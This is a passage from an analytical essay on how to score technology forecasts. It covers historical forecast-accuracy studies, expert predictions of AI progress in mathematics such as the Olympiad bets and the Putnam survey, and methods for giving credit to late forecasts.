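A better test needs a long list of forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, listing 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade each item, and about 45% counted as accurate (Muehlhauser, 2017). Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90% to 95% to come true.

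*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

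In 1967, "Not Yet" would have been a fair grade for the 1957 forecast. It would also have been a fair grade in 2000 for the forecast of human hibernation, which still hasn't been achieved. The grade covers both late forecasts and forecasts that will never come true, because judges cannot tell them apart.

The largest study of this kind began as work for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how a team led by Carie Mullins collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Nearly 200 were too vague or otherwise unsuitable to assess, and the team could check 1,055 of the rest. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones.

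Some of the same researchers had published a smaller study with a clear rule for lateness. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, explain that a forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

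Under that rule, a ten-year forecast can be three years late and still count as a success. The 1957 forecast therefore had until November 1970, but the theorem appeared 55.5 years after that. A forecaster who had named any year from 2011 to 2055 in 1957 would have passed, because the allowance grows with the length of the forecast. Long-range forecasters did much worse even with this larger allowance.

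*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) also found that asking experts produced the most forecasts that came true, whether or not on time, while extrapolating from numbers gave the most accurate dates. Simon fits that pattern well, since he was an expert on what programs could do but had no measured trend for estimating when one would prove an important theorem.

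Nobody seems to have measured the share of missed forecasts that come true decades later, which would be the most useful figure here. Fye left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, and a study would need to follow failed forecasts for another half-century to catch a case like the 1957 one. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, gave up on learning much from old forecasts. Too many were vague, hardly any came with probabilities, and there was usually nothing to compare them with. The foundation was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Mullins and Fye had used for comparison.

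### Do forecasts of machine ability come too early?

The 1957 forecast is a standard example for people who think AI experts always expect too much too soon. Much of the evidence from the following decades supports them. According to Muehlhauser, in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected it within 20 to 50 years. Both periods had ended by 2022, so most of the respondents were too early.

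In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found weak support for the popular explanation that experts like to predict success about 20 years ahead, when it is near enough to attract interest but too far away to embarrass them soon. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. Good's three dates, at 20, 16 and 24 years, all fall in that range. Simon's ten-year forecast was bolder because he was likely to be still working when it ran out.

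Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Several people, including Good, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. Like Simon and Newell, the researchers working on general AI were more optimistic than others in the field.

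For technology in general, however, Fye found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This result may understate how often forecasts are too early, because the comparison can easily leave out forecasts of things that have never arrived.

Recent forecasts about machines and mathematics have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. One of the best documented came from a November 2021 argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score, and Google DeepMind soon reported one too. *OpenAI's gold medal performance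 on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) recorded OpenAI's announcement the same day. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but he had also thought a gold unlikely.

Other forecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute asked nearly the same question in a 2022 tournament. Its specialists put the probability of gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and its superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, put it at 2.3%.

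In a second forecast, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But Christiano had decided in advance that the hardest problem would be Problem 6 unless it was about algebra and Problem 3 was about combinatorics, in which case it would be Problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3. In 2025 the rule selected Problem 6, which both gold-level models failed to solve. So the event he thought unlikely did not happen, but it would have if his rule had always selected Problem 6.

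Researchers had been even more cautious a few years earlier. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. The middle estimate for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition was about 35 years. Two systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 competition, nine years after the survey. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would routinely come up with and prove theorems fit for the top journals, which is close to the stricter reading of the 1957 forecast. The middle estimate was a little over 40 years, or around 2060, and the question is still open.

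| Event | Forecast by | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | About 2050 | All 12 problems of the 2025 contest solved |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano | 2021 | 8% | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least 16% | The same |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | The same |
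| Hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | Christiano | 2021 | 4% | Not solved, under his rule |
| Top-journal theorems, statements included | Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | About 2060 | Open |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI | Litt | July 2025 | Not "clearly on the horizon" | Proved in November 2026 |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of its seven rows concern the same event, and an event with an 8% chance should still happen about one time in twelve. Forecasts about things AI did in 2025 and 2026 are also easier to find now than forecasts about things it failed to do, which attract less attention. Daniel Litt, whom Willison quoted, gave neither a date nor a probability. Not every forecaster was too cautious. Eric Schmidt predicted "world-class mathematicians" made of software within a year, which was, if anything, slightly too early.

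The Riemann hypothesis shows how little evidence forecasters had. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used it as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it needed a new insight and not just more work. They took its age as weak evidence that a proof was probably not close. We can turn that into a rough estimate by assuming that 2012 was a random moment between the problem's statement and its solution. The problem was then 153 years old, so the chance of a solution in the next 14 years was 14 / (153 + 14), or about 8%. The proof came in the fourteenth year. The estimate was reasonable, but it used only the problem's age and did not account for computers getting better at mathematics.

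No fixed correction works for forecasts of what machines will do. Adding decades to every date would have improved the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s but made most of those in the table worse. Simon extrapolated from a fast start, while later forecasters had seen decades of disappointment. Muehlhauser thinks the field had learned to avoid overclaiming, and the collection he studied has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. That caution was sensible for a long time but later became a source of error.

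### Three ways to give credit

The simplest way to judge the 1957 forecast is by its deadline alone, which gives it no credit. Anyone could apply this rule in 1967, and no excuse about timing can change the result. But it gives the same mark to a forecast that misses by a month and to one that never comes true. It also favours people who avoid dates, since Boehm's "someday" could never fail. The best answer to this second problem is to refuse credit to undated forecasts, but that doesn't solve the first. Simon's predictions about the theorem and about psychology had both failed by 1967, and the rule doesn't count what has happened to them since.

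A late forecast could also earn partial credit that shrinks with the lag. Kott and Perconti allowed partial credit, such as a half or three quarters, in their study of military forecasts, but they based it on how much of the predicted technology existed, not on how late it was. To score lateness, somebody has to decide how fast the credit should fall. Simon's talk of an "error factor" suggests dividing the predicted time by the actual time, while a planner might prefer to halve the credit for every ten years of delay.

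| Prediction | Lag in years | Predicted time divided by actual time | Credit halved every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 29.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Important theorem | 58.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Psychology | Still growing | 0, so far | 0, so far |

The forecast gives no basis for choosing between the two columns, and for the theorem one mark is more than eight times the other. The choice depends on what the scorer cares about. By the first method, predicting one year and waiting seven is as bad as predicting ten and waiting seventy. People planning a research budget or a career would find the second mistake much worse.

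Whatever formula is used, partial credit also rewards forecasters for making as many predictions as possible, because a late forecast can only gain points. Somebody who announces a hundred plausible inventions, all due within ten years, will collect points for the rest of the century. Kahn and Wiener's list would have kept gaining points in this way, even though they were badly overconfident. Subtracting points for every prediction that is still unfulfilled would fix this, but it requires a complete list of the forecaster's predictions.

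The third approach gives one mark for the event and another for the date. The evidence supports this approach best, because Fye found that the methods that best predict whether something will happen are not the ones that best predict when. Similarly, Muehlhauser's impression is that past futurists were much better than other people at judging what was feasible, but often too optimistic about dates. Separate marks would give readers reason to take Simon seriously about what computers could eventually do and to ignore his schedule.

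A rule that forgives Simon for getting the date wrong should also forgive his critic Hubert Dreyfus for imprecise wording. Dreyfus, a philosopher, attacked the AI research of the day in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, but notes that he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods. Dreyfus was a good guide to the next few decades but, if his readers took him at his word, a poor guide to what came after. Simon was a poor guide to those decades but a good one to the later period.

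However, a forecaster can hardly lose the mark for the event, because until it happens, supporters can say it is still to come, as Tetlock's experts did. The psychology prediction could remain pending forever. The event therefore needs its own, later deadline. With a limit of a century, for example, the theorem forecast would pass with 31 years to spare, and the psychology prediction would fail in 2057 if nothing changed.

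A forecast should also get more credit the more surprising the event was. Predicting in 1957 that computers would get faster deserves almost none, while predicting something that most experts thought impossible deserves a lot. The theorem forecast falls somewhere in between. Russell and Wang would not have been surprised that a machine could prove new theorems, but neither had explicitly predicted an important one. Nobody polled mathematicians at the time, so how much credit to give for surprise is a matter of judgement. The date is easier to score, because it was wrong by a factor of nearly seven.
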